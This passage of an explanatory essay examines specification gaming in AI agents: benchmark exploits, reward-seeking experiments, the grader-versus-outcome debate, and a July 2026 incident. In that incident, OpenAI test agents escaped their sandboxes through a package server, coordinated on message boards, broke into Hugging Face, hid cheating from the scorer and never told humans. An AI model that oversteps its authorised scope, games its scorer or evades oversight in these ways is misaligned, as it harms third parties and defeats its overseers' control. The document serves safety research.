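| Logical bug | Uses a flaw in the game's code | 34.8% | 8% to 50% |
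| Prompt reading | Reads the opponent's private instructions | 17.5% | 0% to 60% |
| Prompt editing | Inserts text into what the opponent sees | 3.8% | 0% to 31.4% |

Roth and colleagues also checked whether the exploits improved an agent's chance of winning. Reading the hidden solution reliably did, but the bugs helped only in some games. In Wordle, where the player guesses a five-letter word, the flawed code filled out short guesses with letters from the secret word, so guessing a single letter revealed most of the answer. Although the bugs helped less consistently, agents used them nearly three times as often as the hidden solutions, perhaps because the bugs were easier to come across. A weak model can also trigger a bug by accident, as the researchers acknowledge, so that figure probably includes some mistakes.

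Most models used the exploits more often when the researchers made the honest route harder by allowing fewer guesses in Wordle or adding disks to the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. An agent that can easily win by playing fairly has little to gain from looking through the files.

Another test let agents remember earlier games. Each of five models played 20 runs of ten Wordle games, with the answer to each game hidden in a file. Two of the models, Qwen 3.6 Plus and Kimi K2.5, never used the exploit. The other three often needed several games to discover it, but a model that had used it once almost always used it again. Roth and colleagues take the repetition as evidence of deliberate exploitation. It is at least evidence that an agent is more likely to use a winning route once it remembers one, so the rate at which fresh agents find that route no longer predicts what this agent will do next.

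The two models' clean record offers limited reassurance, because twenty runs without an exploit rule out only exploit rates above about 14%, with 95% confidence. In a separate Wordle test, both models used the hidden file in every run when the instructions gave its location, and in none when they had to find it themselves. The models seem to have been held back more by their inability to find the file than by restraint, although opening a file that the instructions point to is not a serious violation.

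### The objection that most exploits are harmless

Reading a planted answer hurts nobody, and OpenAI called its boat's behaviour in a video game "harmless and amusing". Much of the cheating in real tests is equally mild. For *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman searched old transcripts at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. On two public benchmarks, agents had succeeded by cheating in well under 1% of logs, typically by looking up an answer or a newer version of the code. Someone could therefore accept that exploits score well and still doubt that harmful ones do. Whether a high-scoring plan is harmful depends on the situation.

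A search that ignores harm does nothing to avoid it. If two plans have the same score and one of them hurts someone, the search is equally likely to keep either. Suppose that only one plan in a million is harmful overall, but one in 20 is harmful among the plans with the top score. A search strong enough to reach the top score will then run a harmful plan about 5% of the time, which is 50,000 times as often as picking plans at random. Such a search raises the risk of harm whenever harmful plans are more common among the top-scoring plans than among all plans.

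Sometimes the harm itself produces the score. Lehman and colleagues describe a 1997 university tournament in which programs played five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an infinite board. One evolved player won many games by making a move extremely far away. Opposing programs expanded their boards to include the move, ran out of memory and crashed, which forfeited the match. If a person had done this on purpose, it would have been a denial-of-service attack, but evolution favoured the move because it won games.

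In an internal benchmark, agents were supposed to exploit a particular known vulnerability, but Hamin and Edelman found that in at least 4.8% of logs they succeeded by crashing the target server instead. This shows that a destructive method can earn credit meant for a more careful one. The figure is little evidence of how often an agent doing office work would crash something, because these were test servers and the assignment was already an attack.

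### Where payoff and harm go together

The link between harm and a high score is strongest where people compete for something scarce. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) gives models the role of a salesperson whose valid sales fall short of a quota on the last day of the quarter. The model can reach the quota by, for example, recording a colleague's sale as its own, which takes credit for the sale away from the colleague. Similarly, an agent that moves one person up a waitlist moves others down. The link is weaker when an agent copies an answer from a file, because the file remains intact for everyone else.

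Harmful routes also tend to score well when care takes effort but doesn't raise the score. *Incident-Arena* gives the example of a repair agent that intentionally substitutes a temporary recovery for a durable fix to pass the checks. The service may fail again after the agent has been scored. Checks that run for longer, or that inspect the cause of the fault, would make a temporary recovery less likely to score well.

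An exploit can do more harm on a shared or live system, though its reward may be the same. In Gui's sandbox, a search of the disk reached only a disposable container. On a developer's own computer, the same commands would reach personal files, other projects and credentials. Caldwell and colleagues point out that security-testing agents mostly work on clients' live systems, so any harm from an action outside the agreed limits falls on a third party.

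In 2021 Schneier expected AI to find its first novel hacks in finance, where the rules are formal and feedback is precise. He thought the ambiguity of most other human systems would protect them in the near term. That protection has since weakened, because language models can work from ordinary instructions and messages. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found gaming in customer service as well as in code. Some models shared a rating link more often with friendly customers than with hostile ones.

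The link is weak where an honest plan scores as well as any exploit and is easier to find. Designers can sometimes arrange this. In the helpdesk task, the honest plan would tie with the violation if the grader gave full marks for reporting that normal access does not reveal the code. Deducting points for changing the ticket's owner would put the honest plan ahead, if the grader can detect the change.

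## Whether a well-designed agent would reject such routes itself

A harmful route that scores well does no damage if the agent or its surroundings rule it out in time. The main philosophical dispute behind the fourth premise is whether developers can build an agent that reliably rejects such routes. Some researchers think any strong search puts pressure on every safeguard, including the agent's own judgement. Others think the pressure comes from a particular way of designing agents.

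### How a search finds its evaluator's errors

A common model of planning divides an agent into a generator that proposes plans and an evaluator that scores them. As in regressional Goodhart, the top-scoring plan tends to be one that the evaluator overrates, which is also called the optimizer's curse. If all plans are equally good and the evaluator's errors are normally distributed, the evaluator overrates the top-scoring plan by an average of about 1.5 standard deviations when there are ten plans, 3.2 when there are 1,000, and 4.9 when there are a million.

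The search does not have to aim at the errors to find them. A game-playing agent may use one network to suggest moves, another to predict the resulting positions and a third to estimate how good those positions are. Because the search keeps the line of play with the highest estimate, it will favour positions that the third network overrates. The effect is much the same as if an opponent were looking for that network's mistakes.

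Systems that perform very well on average can still have serious weaknesses. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, describes an attack on KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go at a superhuman level. Using less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, FAR.AI trained an opponent that won 97% of its games against it. Letting KataGo search further made it harder to beat but did not remove the weakness. However, the opponent was a separate program trained to win, so the result is stronger evidence that such weaknesses exist than that an agent would encounter them in its own planning.

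### The argument from learning

Language models usually have no separate generator and evaluator, so an argument that relies on that separation may not apply to them. *Training of superintelligence is secretly adversarial* bases its case on learning instead. Developers rely on assumptions about what training will produce, for example that a model trained only to predict text will not learn to plan far ahead. Each assumption is either true or false, and nobody can force a true one to fail. If all of them are true, a better learner poses no danger.

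But developers are also training the model to find out what is true. If one of their assumptions is false, a better learner is more likely to discover this, or something that follows from it. The developers would then be safer with a weaker model, even though their training is making it stronger. This conflict exists even if nobody, including the model, intends harm.

The essay illustrates the point with an experiment in which the biologist Michael Wade repeatedly selected groups of insects for small adult populations. Some groups had fewer offspring, as one might have hoped, or took longer to develop, but in others the insects ate more of one another's eggs and larvae. Each of these changes kept the population small, which was all Wade selected for. Similarly, training can reinforce code with a security hole that the developer cannot detect.

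A commenter on the essay objects that a false assumption can do harm whether or not the system discovers it, as in a badly designed nuclear reactor. An intelligent system could also know that an assumption will fail and do nothing about it, so the learning argument supports the third premise, reach, better than the fourth. A capable agent will probably learn which limits don't hold, but what it does with that knowledge depends on what it is trying to achieve.

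The reply in the same discussion is that the key assumptions are about the learner, such as whether a model trained on human text will learn to think as humans do. If developers are wrong about that, they may also be wrong about the agent's aims.

### Wanting the outcome or wanting the score

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argues that making an agent search for whichever plan a grader rates highest is a bad design choice. Such an agent gains by fooling the grader, while the grader has to avoid being fooled, so the two parts work against each other. In 2022 Turner was about 95% confident that nobody would train a grader that could withstand an agent of comparable intelligence.

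Turner's alternative is an agent that values the outcome itself, meaning only that the agent's representation of the outcome steers its decisions. If such an agent carried out a plan it had overrated, it would get less of what it values, so it has reason to avoid fooling itself.

Suppose an agent has to plan a week's holiday using an enjoyment-rater, a model trained on travellers' reviews to predict how much someone will enjoy an itinerary, from 0 to 10. In the reviews, people who saw more sights tended to be happier, so the rater gives a quiet week by a lake 8.5 and a week with 60 museums 9.9, although hardly anyone would enjoy visiting that many.

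If the agent's aim is the highest rating, it has no reason to reject the museum plan, and understanding why the rater is wrong would only help it find a plan that scores 9.95. If its aim is an enjoyable holiday, it treats the rating as evidence of how enjoyable the plan would be. It can then notice that the plan requires more than eight museums a day and conclude that the rater has failed. It can also avoid such failures by starting from holidays that people have liked and comparing a few variations, rather than generating a million itineraries and choosing the one with the highest rating.

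Turner accepts that such an agent may still overrate a bad plan and carry it out, as people do. But it isn't looking for plans that it overrates, so it should come across fewer of them. Turner also doesn't object to all grading. Someone who thinks of three ways to spend an evening and picks the one that sounds most fun has graded them, but they want a good evening rather than a high grade.

Others who doubt the adversarial picture point out that human values are not robust to every possible input. A sufficiently well-crafted book could probably convince almost anyone of something false, but this mostly doesn't cause problems because people don't go looking for such a book. Similarly, users have found many prompts that make chatbots misbehave, but a chatbot doesn't steer itself towards those prompts, so people who aren't trying to break it rarely see it misbehave.

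Quintin Pope similarly argues in *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* that a system trained to predict things does not necessarily want the world to become easier to predict, just as people don't organise their lives around seeing well. Pope adds that most fields work without a security mindset, including child-rearing, which Pope considers an important analogue of training a model.

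The chatbot argument is less convincing now that agents partly choose their own inputs. A chatbot that answers one message has little influence over what it reads next, but an agent opens files, runs commands and reads the results. The models that Gui tested, for example, went looking for leaked answers on their own. The comparison with people also has limits, because some people reason their way into strange ideologies without anyone deceiving them, and an agent may consider far more ideas than a person would.

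### When the exploit looks like a good idea

An agent that values an outcome guards only against what it regards as errors. Suppose developers try to make an agent value enjoyable holidays by rewarding it whenever travellers come home with happy photographs. The agent may learn to value the photographs instead, and might then book a week of sessions with a good portrait photographer. The developers would call this an exploit, but the plan does achieve what the agent values. The problem now arises in training, where developers have to instil the right values, rather than in planning, where an agent might trick its grader.

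Turner replies that the values need not be perfect. If one person loves pink diamonds and another loves white ones, both would use great power to make diamonds, but an agent that wants high estimates of diamond production would use that power to raise the estimates. Critics doubt that mistakes in training will usually be as mild as a preference for the wrong colour. If a trainer sometimes rewards a picture of a diamond by mistake, the agent may come to value pictures.

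It is hard to predict which kind of mistake will be typical, and ordinary tests can miss the bad kind. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* studied language models in four controlled environments where they could learn shortcuts, such as behaving safely only in situations that looked like tests or altering a score field they could edit. In some cases, the models' normal performance score stayed the same or rose as the shortcut became more common.

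An agent can still fail in this way if it considers only a few plans. If a holiday agent compares three itineraries, an earlier process produced them, and the same flaw may have shaped all three. An agent that values happy photographs can go wrong even if it considers only one plan.

Turner's argument also doesn't cover every plan that harms other people. Suppose the hotel by the lake is full, and the agent finds it can cancel another guest's reservation. The traveller would enjoy the room, so the agent has not overrated the plan. As with the gym booking, an agent that values only its user's benefit has no reason to refuse. An agent's interest in not fooling itself helps protect its user from bad plans, but it protects strangers only if the agent also values their interests.

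### A limit as a value or an obstacle

Whether an agent rejects such routes itself depends mainly on whether respecting a limit is part of what it wants or the limit is only an obstacle. Suppose two agents each gain 3 points from getting the lakeside room. The first loses 10 points if anyone discovers that it cancelled a guest's booking, while the second loses 10 points for the cancellation itself. If the chance of discovery is 50%, the first agent expects to lose 5 points for a gain of 3, so it leaves the booking alone. If the chance is 10%, it expects to lose only 1 point, so it cancels. The second agent refuses in both cases because its penalty doesn't depend on discovery.

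Whenever the chance of discovery is above 30%, the two agents behave identically. A test under close supervision would therefore not distinguish them.

A longer search makes the first agent more dangerous, because it can look for ways to avoid discovery as well as for better rooms. The second agent has no use for secrecy, but it could still find an action it doesn't count as a cancellation, such as marking the guest as a no-show. The limit therefore has to cover the harm, not just one way of causing it. An agent that recognises a limit and goes on regardless, as happened in the Hugging Face intrusion, looks more like the first.

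### Training may make the choice

Developers cannot simply write down what a language model wants. They choose a training method, and some methods reward exploiting an evaluator more than others. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* compares several methods in which a helper model trains or checks the main one. It rates the main model's ability to exploit the helper and its incentive to do so:

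| Method | Ability | Incentive | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on a learned reward model | Medium | High | High |
| Oversight with AI assistance, such as debate between models | Medium | High | High |
| Imitating human examples | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Imitation, extended by letting the model consult copies of itself | High | Low | Medium |
| Tools that audit the model but don't train it | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

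These ratings are FAR.AI's subjective judgements. They support Turner's view that the pressure depends on the design, since a model that learns by imitation is trained to match examples rather than to raise a grader's score. A model that consults copies of itself has an incentive to avoid questions that would make the copies fail. But imitation alone only gets a model to about human performance, which gives developers a reason to use reinforcement learning as well. An audit can also create some pressure without supplying a reward, because if developers abandon the training runs that fail it, the models they keep will include any that passed by exploiting its flaws.

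Turner distinguishes between using a grader in training and building an agent that wants high grades. Rewarding an agent for touching diamonds may teach it to seek diamonds without making it care about the reward. Training could still unintentionally produce an agent that seeks reward, because seeking reward works in every training environment, while seeking diamonds works only where there are diamonds. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* suggests that training may favour a single goal that applies in all contexts, because widely applicable ways of thinking get reinforced more often. In the toy mathematical model in *Physics of RL*, varied enough training can make reward-seeking dominant even if it is very unlikely at the start.

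### Changing what a model believes about its grader

An experiment can separate the two kinds of agent by changing what a model believes its grader rewards. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) did this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, using versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of reinforcement learning, before any safety training. They trained two copies of each version on invented documents, such as news articles and memos. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing a task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and the other learned the reverse. The researchers used training because a capable model might have disbelieved the same claims in a prompt or recognised a test.

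Each model then had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to finish its coding task. The table shows how often each model broke the promise.

| Stage of training | Believes the grader rewards completion | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

If keeping the promise had been one of the late model's goals, it should have kept it under both beliefs. If its main goal had been to follow its developers, it should have broken the promise less often when the leadership demanded honesty, but it did so far more often. Its honesty depended mostly on what it believed the grader wanted. A second test, in which the model could avoid bad consequences by falsifying regulatory reports, produced the same pattern.

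The trend also appeared in choices with no moral content, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in code. Across 14 coding evaluations, later versions sided more with the grader against users, the leadership or an invented EU law. The results changed comparatively little when two of those other authorities conflicted. The researchers also tested gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with publicly available weights. The average shift towards the grader's preference was 86 percentage points in a version trained to cheat on tests and 33 in the original.

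This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can lead a model to treat a limit as an obstacle, but it has some gaps. The o3 versions had no safety training, so the rates may not carry over to released models. The increase in grader-following was clear on two of the four main coding evaluations and mixed on the other two. The method was also partly wrong when Højmark and colleagues checked it on a model they had trained to please users, which appeared to lean slightly towards the grader on three of four evaluations. They think the model had not learned the preference well, which is plausible because the method worked better on models trained to please the grader or the leadership.

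An agent can also follow a grader without searching for its mistakes. When the late model believed that the grader rewarded honesty, it broke its promise less often than the early model did. The early model was less sensitive to the grader, as Turner would hope, but it still broke the promise in about a quarter of runs when it held the same belief, so low sensitivity to a grader doesn't ensure that an agent keeps its promises.

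A more direct test of this claim would involve harm to a third party, such as the hotel guest who might lose a room. Researchers would show the agent how to cancel the booking, so that a refusal couldn't just mean it had failed to find the route. They would then vary how likely the agent thinks it is to be caught and how long it can search. The results would support Turner's side if the agent kept refusing even when it believed nobody would find out, and if a longer search didn't lead it to other ways of taking the room. The case for adversarial pressure would be stronger if the agent began cancelling bookings once it thought it was unlikely to be caught, or used the extra time to find a way around the limit.

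## The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026, premise by premise

In July 2026, something close to this experiment happened by accident. Hundreds of OpenAI's agents were taking a hacking test when they learned of a way into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Without being asked, most of them joined the break-in to look for something on the servers that would help them pass the test.

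Two detailed accounts appeared on August 26. OpenAI published its technical report, and *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what three outside researchers found during six days at OpenAI's offices. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research.

### The test and the package server

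*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an agent can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Its 898 tasks are built from real flaws in widely used programs, in the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome, and in Linux. The agent gets a description of one flaw and an input that triggers it. To prove it has broken in, the agent must retrieve a secret string, called a flag, from the target machine. In the original design, a second AI system then reads the record of the attempt and fails the agent if it used some other flaw. Wang and colleagues did not have a known solution for every task, and they accept that some of the flaws may be impossible to exploit.

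OpenAI switched off its usual safeguards against hacking for the test to find out the most its models could do. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated environment that was supposed to have no open connection to the internet. The agents still needed to install software, so OpenAI let them all use one package server, a program called Artifactory that keeps copies of software packages. The agents used this server to get out of their sandboxes and to make contact with one another.

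### From a missing file to a break-in

The trouble began while agents were doing ordinary tasks. On May 8, during training, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using online files that it could not open. It tried to break into the package server to reach them but failed. Four days later, another agent needed a missing protein database and left a note on the server asking whether anyone had it. Other agents found such notes and added their own. By May 26, some had used the server to get onto the internet.

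On June 26, agents taking ExploitGym gained administrator control of the server. A monitoring tool flagged their activity the next day, but on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On July 4, the agents' heavy use of the server made it unavailable. OpenAI then discovered the compromise, rebuilt the server, blocked the route it knew about, and resumed its hacking tests on July 7.

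| Date in July | What happened |
|---|---|
| 7–8 | OpenAI launches tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym. Some reach the internet and set up new message boards on the rebuilt server. |
| 9 | Agents take over a sandbox that a customer had rented from the cloud company Modal, which gives them easier internet access. |
| 10 | An agent finds 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and posts them on the main board. |
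| 11 | Agents obtain secrets from a Hugging Face server early in the morning and run their own commands there in the afternoon. |
| 12–13 | Agents gain administrator-level access to part of Hugging Face's systems and copy private data and code. Hugging Face shuts them out on July 13. |
| 16 | Hugging Face announces an intrusion by an unknown attacker. |
| 19–21 | OpenAI investigates a new alert, connects it to Hugging Face and makes the incident public. |

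About 1,200 agents used the main board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 agents took part in the attack. Even if OpenAI launched only 20,000 agents, the attackers were 3.5% of the total. The attackers ran code on 41 of the machines that process datasets for Hugging Face.

Hugging Face saw the intrusion as an attack. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes more than 17,000 recorded events and an adversary working at machine speed. The company had already reported the intrusion to law enforcement, and it found no tampering with public models or datasets. OpenAI understood the intrusion no better than Hugging Face did. On July 17 it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data.

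### Existence: the flaws were there

The agents used several previously unknown flaws. In the package server alone, they found one that gave them administrator control in June and others that got them out of the sandbox in July. Willison (2026) points to the release notes for a repaired version of the server, which credit OpenAI with finding eight flaws. Hugging Face's system for processing datasets had two weaknesses that let a malicious dataset run code, and the company has since fixed both.

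Other parts of the route relied on ordinary carelessness. People had left working credentials in public places, and the application on Modal did not require a login. In Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*, Alan Woodward, a professor of cybersecurity, says that the agents did not invent a wholly new method of hacking. They stood out for combining several weaknesses and continuing into a live system.

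The strongest evidence for this premise is that it still held after the repair in early July. OpenAI blocked the route that agents had used in June and brought the new server online on July 6, but agents were back on the internet just after midnight on July 8.

An attack route with many steps can be stopped at any one of them. Joshua Saxe, a security entrepreneur who has worked on AI at Meta, suggests in the same article that OpenAI should have cut its test environment off from the outside world entirely. Flaws in the package server would then have given access only to the rest of the test environment. OpenAI had left indirect connections open because it judged that some work needed packages or web pages.

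### Payoff: the honest route was blocked

Of the 898 tasks, 198 had not been solved by any model OpenAI tested, across many attempts. These tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as one that some model had solved.

The payoff premise predicts this pattern, but differences in running time would also produce some of it. An agent that solves its task stops, while one that can't solve it keeps running and has more time to find the board. Unsolved tasks would then be overrepresented on the board even if the agents stuck on them were no more inclined to cheat. Both effects probably contributed, and the published figures don't separate them.

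Wang and colleagues had already seen agents leave the intended path on a smaller scale. In their runs, GPT-5.5 captured 210 flags, 90 of them through a flaw other than the one in its instructions. Usually the agent had found an easier flaw nearby. In rarer cases it abandoned the assigned flaw as useless and looked for a new one. A search scored on capturing flags behaves this way, and in that setting it harmed nobody.

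A task that went unsolved may still be solvable. Wijk and colleagues cite an estimate by ExploitGym's creators that 30–40% of the tasks cannot be solved with the assigned flaw, well above OpenAI's 22%. OpenAI's figure may be lower because OpenAI left out the second check and accepted any correct flag, so agents could pass some of these tasks by another route.

Because the check was missing, the break-in was also pointless. Within hours of opening the main board, agents had worked out how to produce correct flags without hacking their targets. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents could have submitted these flags for a perfect score. But OpenAI's instructions had warned them that other methods would fail, and they had read about the second check in the ExploitGym paper. So they spent days looking for a way past a check that did not exist, and broke into another company's servers while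 doing so.

The payoff premise therefore holds here only for the score the agents expected, which is enough to cause harm. Even if a designer confirms that no harmful route raises the real score, an agent that believes one does may still take it.

### Did the agents want answers or the scorer?

The two August accounts differ on what the agents were looking for. OpenAI writes that the agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions online, which would make this a familiar kind of reward hacking. Scientific American had earlier given the same explanation. Wijk and colleagues think the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked so they could fool it.

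Their evidence comes from 100 agents that joined the attack during the peak hour of recruitment. An AI system read each agent's reasoning and labelled its motives, often more than one. It labelled 97 agents as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or in records of other agents' attempts. When it had to pick a main motive, it chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%. Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check these labels carefully. They also warn that the two motives are hard to tell apart, and that an agent might want a record of another agent's attempt for either reason.

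The accounts may partly describe different moments. Agents began searching for credentials on July 9, after one noticed a restricted dataset of another model's attempts at a similar test. By July 10, most messages on the board concerned ways to trick the scorer, and the attack that took over the board on July 11 grew out of that work. Many agents had no definite plan and were just looking for something interesting to share.

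On balance, the scorer explanation fits the agents' behaviour better. The answer to one task helps only the agents that have that task, while knowledge of the scorer could help every agent on the board, and the agents worked together as if they all stood to gain. The difference also matters for prevention, because keeping answers out of reach would have removed the motive to look for them but not the motive to learn about the scorer. Giving full marks for showing that a task is impossible would have weakened both motives.

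### Reach: time, numbers and shared discoveries

OpenAI gave its agents different amounts of reasoning, in some cases far more than its products allow. Some agents ran for several days. OpenAI found that the longer a model could work, the more likely it was to probe its sandbox and eventually join the board.

Some models benefit more from extra time than others. When Wang and colleagues allowed six hours per task instead of two, Claude Opus 4.6 made almost no progress after the first half hour, while Claude Mythos Preview was still solving new tasks well after two hours. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often stopped early because they judged the assigned flaw unusable. The models in the OpenAI incident rarely gave up on a task. Such persistence helps with hard tasks, but it can also keep an agent searching for other options when the assigned task is impossible.

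The number of agents also mattered. If each had only a one-in-10,000 chance of starting a message board, at least one of 20,000 agents would do so about 86% of the time. The real chance was probably higher. On July 8, two agents started boards about five hours apart, the second without knowing of the first. Agents had been leaving each other notes since May. Other companies' agents have also improvised boards, including in an incident at the UK's AI Security Institute.

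Once a board existed, an agent could read about a route instead of having to discover one. The agent that posted the credentials on July 10 found a way to extract secrets from Hugging Face the next morning. A second agent reproduced the method and posted it, and hundreds of others stopped what they were doing. That afternoon a third agent managed to run its own commands. As in the six-step exploit example, the agents could keep each step that worked and search only for the next, but here different agents could find the steps.

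A failure rate measured on agents that work alone is of little use for predicting how a group like this will behave. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% soon joined the attack. But the attackers made up at most a few percent of all the agents OpenAI had launched. The right forecast for the next group depends on whether its agents can find somewhere to talk.

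Some agents that were running low on budget also agreed to risky experiments that could ruin their own attempts but would help the others learn about the scorer. OpenAI had trained its models to work with other agents through an approved tool, and it believes they carried the habit over to improvised channels. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the group reached milestones that even a long-running agent probably could not have reached alone. They are less sure how much of the coordination helped, since much of it may have been a distraction. By July 13 the agents had still found no general way past the scorer they imagined.

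### No rejection: most agents knew and went on

People had several chances to stop the agents. The June 27 alert had already linked the suspicious activity to ExploitGym and to an improvised message board. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp how significant the agents' communication was when they repaired the server in July, and it accepts that some early signs could have led to a faster response. It has since expanded its monitoring of its agents' reasoning. It says the current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

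The technical barriers only slowed the agents down. On July 9, for example, OpenAI's network controls blocked one agent's attempt to reach the internet, but the agent then found a way around them through the package server.

The agents often understood the situation, but their own judgement did not stop them either. In samples of 10 to 30 records, Wijk and colleagues found agents stating that the user had authorised only the target server, and found none concluding that hacking Hugging Face was part of the task. One agent acknowledged that the attack was out of scope and then reasoned: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Some agents also tried to hide their cheating from the automated scorer.

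A few agents did show restraint. One recognised the activity as malicious and refused to take part. Another had a key that would have let it reboot or delete Hugging Face's machines, but declined to do so on ethical grounds, although it kept using stolen credentials. A third wanted to email a researcher to ask for access to a dataset and first asked the board for consent. Another agent vetoed the email as social engineering, and the third complied.

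Oddly, the agents treated sending a polite email as off limits but not breaking into a company. They may have cared about some limits and seen others as obstacles, in which case the question of whether a model "respects limits" has no single answer, but there are too few cases to tell. None of the agents told a human what was going on. A search of all the records found only three to six that considered it, and some of those saw no way to do so.

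Individual refusals also offer little protection when many agents know the same route. If each of the 700 attackers had been 90% likely to refuse, about 70 would still have gone ahead, and any of them could have shared the results. For a group, the fourth premise fails only if nearly every agent refuses or something outside the agents blocks the route.

### What training had rewarded

OpenAI reviewed the training of the models involved and found that it had sometimes rewarded this kind of behaviour. In one task, an agent had to publish a post showing a particular time on a private copy of a social media site, but the interface had no way to set the time. The agent explored its surroundings, found that it could take control of the machine, changed the time from there, and was rewarded. Another agent was supposed to recreate a hidden program by testing inputs against it. It instead broke into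 the place where the program was stored, copied it, and was also rewarded.

The rate of out-of-bounds probing increased during one training run that contributed to the main model in the attack. An increase would be expected if a shortcut appeared by chance, earned reward and spread. The increase alone is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because a model also becomes more capable during training and may probe more simply because it can. The rewarded examples make it likely that reward played a part. OpenAI adds that the probing was most common when the expected tools or internet access were missing or broken, and that in training at this scale it is hard to ensure every task can be solved as intended.

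Training also made previously rare behavior more common. The main model had trained during the weeks when the package server offered both a message board and a way onto the internet, and by July, looking for such things was part of its base policy. A failure rate measured in early spring would therefore not have applied to the July model.

### The hundredfold difference

After the incident, OpenAI built an evaluation to measure how often a model compromises infrastructure outside its task while taking ExploitGym. It compared the simple prompts it uses to test research models with the system prompt (a set of standing instructions) and harness (the software that connects a model to its tools) used in its products. With the production versions, the tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than 100-fold. OpenAI calls the experiments preliminary, and it describes the harness as ChatGPT's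 in one place and as that of Codex, its coding agent, in another.

This is the most encouraging result in either account. It suggests that rejection depends heavily on instructions and tools, which developers can change without training a new model. But the rate may not always fall that far, and even after a hundredfold improvement, some cases can remain if there are enough attempts. Suppose that one agent in 100 would compromise something under the simple prompts and one in 10,000 under the production setup. OpenAI could then expect two cases among 20,000 agents instead of 200. That is much better, but two agents may still be enough for an intrusion if they can post their discoveries to the rest.

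OpenAI also tested its "auto-review" system on records from the incident. The system uses a second model to check certain actions before they run, and it can block them. In these preliminary tests, it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record. Unlike a better prompt, it does not rely on the acting agent to reject its own plan.

### How far the case can be generalised

The agents had instructions to hack something, and OpenAI had turned off the safeguards that would normally block such work. An agent whose job is to exploit software will think of exploits far more readily than one that books gym classes, so the rate at which these agents attacked a third party cannot be applied to everyday use. The events of May partly answer this objection, because the agent that first tried to break into the package server was filling in a spreadsheet. But its attempt failed, and most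 of what followed took place in hacking tests.

Wijk and colleagues attribute about 95% of the agents involved in the attack to one research prototype and about 5% to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that OpenAI has released to the public. OpenAI had trained the prototype for persistence and teamwork, among other things, and never meant to release it. The shares don't show which model was more inclined to join, because they also depend on how many agents of each were running. Agents using GPT-5.6 Sol, with reduced safeguards, ran code on a Hugging Face server and read private data.

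OpenAI describes the episode as misaligned behaviour in an outlier scenario, produced by a rare combination of impossible tasks, long persistence and messages from other agents. The combination may well have been rare at this scale, but its individual parts were not. By OpenAI's account, agents had been running into broken tasks, probing the package server and leaving each other notes for two months before the attack.

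OpenAI's word "misaligned" also implies that it does not regard this as an accident involving well-behaved agents. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Scientific American that "rogue" fits if it means going far beyond what OpenAI intended, but not if it means developing malicious goals. On that view, the incident supports the claim that an attack needs no hostile goal. It does not show that an agent with sound values would have done the same.

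The evidence also has gaps. OpenAI set the scope of the outside investigation and could redact non-public information, although Wijk and colleagues say that it noted any removal that was important to their conclusions. They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, to read most of the more than one thousand very long records. They caught it making errors and expect that they missed others. They could not run the prototype.

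Their records also cover only agents that had some contact with the board or the intrusion. They leave out the much larger number that had none, including any that noticed a way out of the sandbox and didn't use it. So the records are good evidence of how agents behaved once other agents were involved, but poor evidence of how often an agent would start behaving this way on its own. Nearly all of the 700 attackers ran on the same model, read the same messages and followed the same few discoveries, so the incident is closer to a single observation than to 700 independent tests of the four premises.

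## How hard today's agents search, and what they can reach

The agents that broke into Hugging Face had days to work and a message board where hundreds of them shared discoveries. Most agents have much less to work with. To judge whether the reach premise holds for them, we need a measure of how hard an agent searches and evidence of what it can find by searching that hard.

### Measuring the pressure

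Optimization pressure can be measured in bits. If the base policy would produce a result at least as good as the search's with probability r, the search has exerted log₂(1/r) bits. A one-in-a-thousand result corresponds to about 10 bits and a one-in-a-million result to about 20. Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) introduced the measure, though it compares a result with all possible outcomes rather than with an agent's usual behaviour. An agent that keeps the best of n plans exerts roughly log₂ n bits, so each doubling of n adds one bit.

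Bits measure how rare a result is, not how much work it took to find. The six-step exploit described earlier scores 20 bits whether the agent finds it in 60 tries with feedback or in a million without. When *Measuring Optimization Power* appeared, commenters objected to this. One gave the example of a string of 10 million identical binary digits. Only two such strings exist, so the result scores 9,999,999 bits, yet a few lines of code can produce it.

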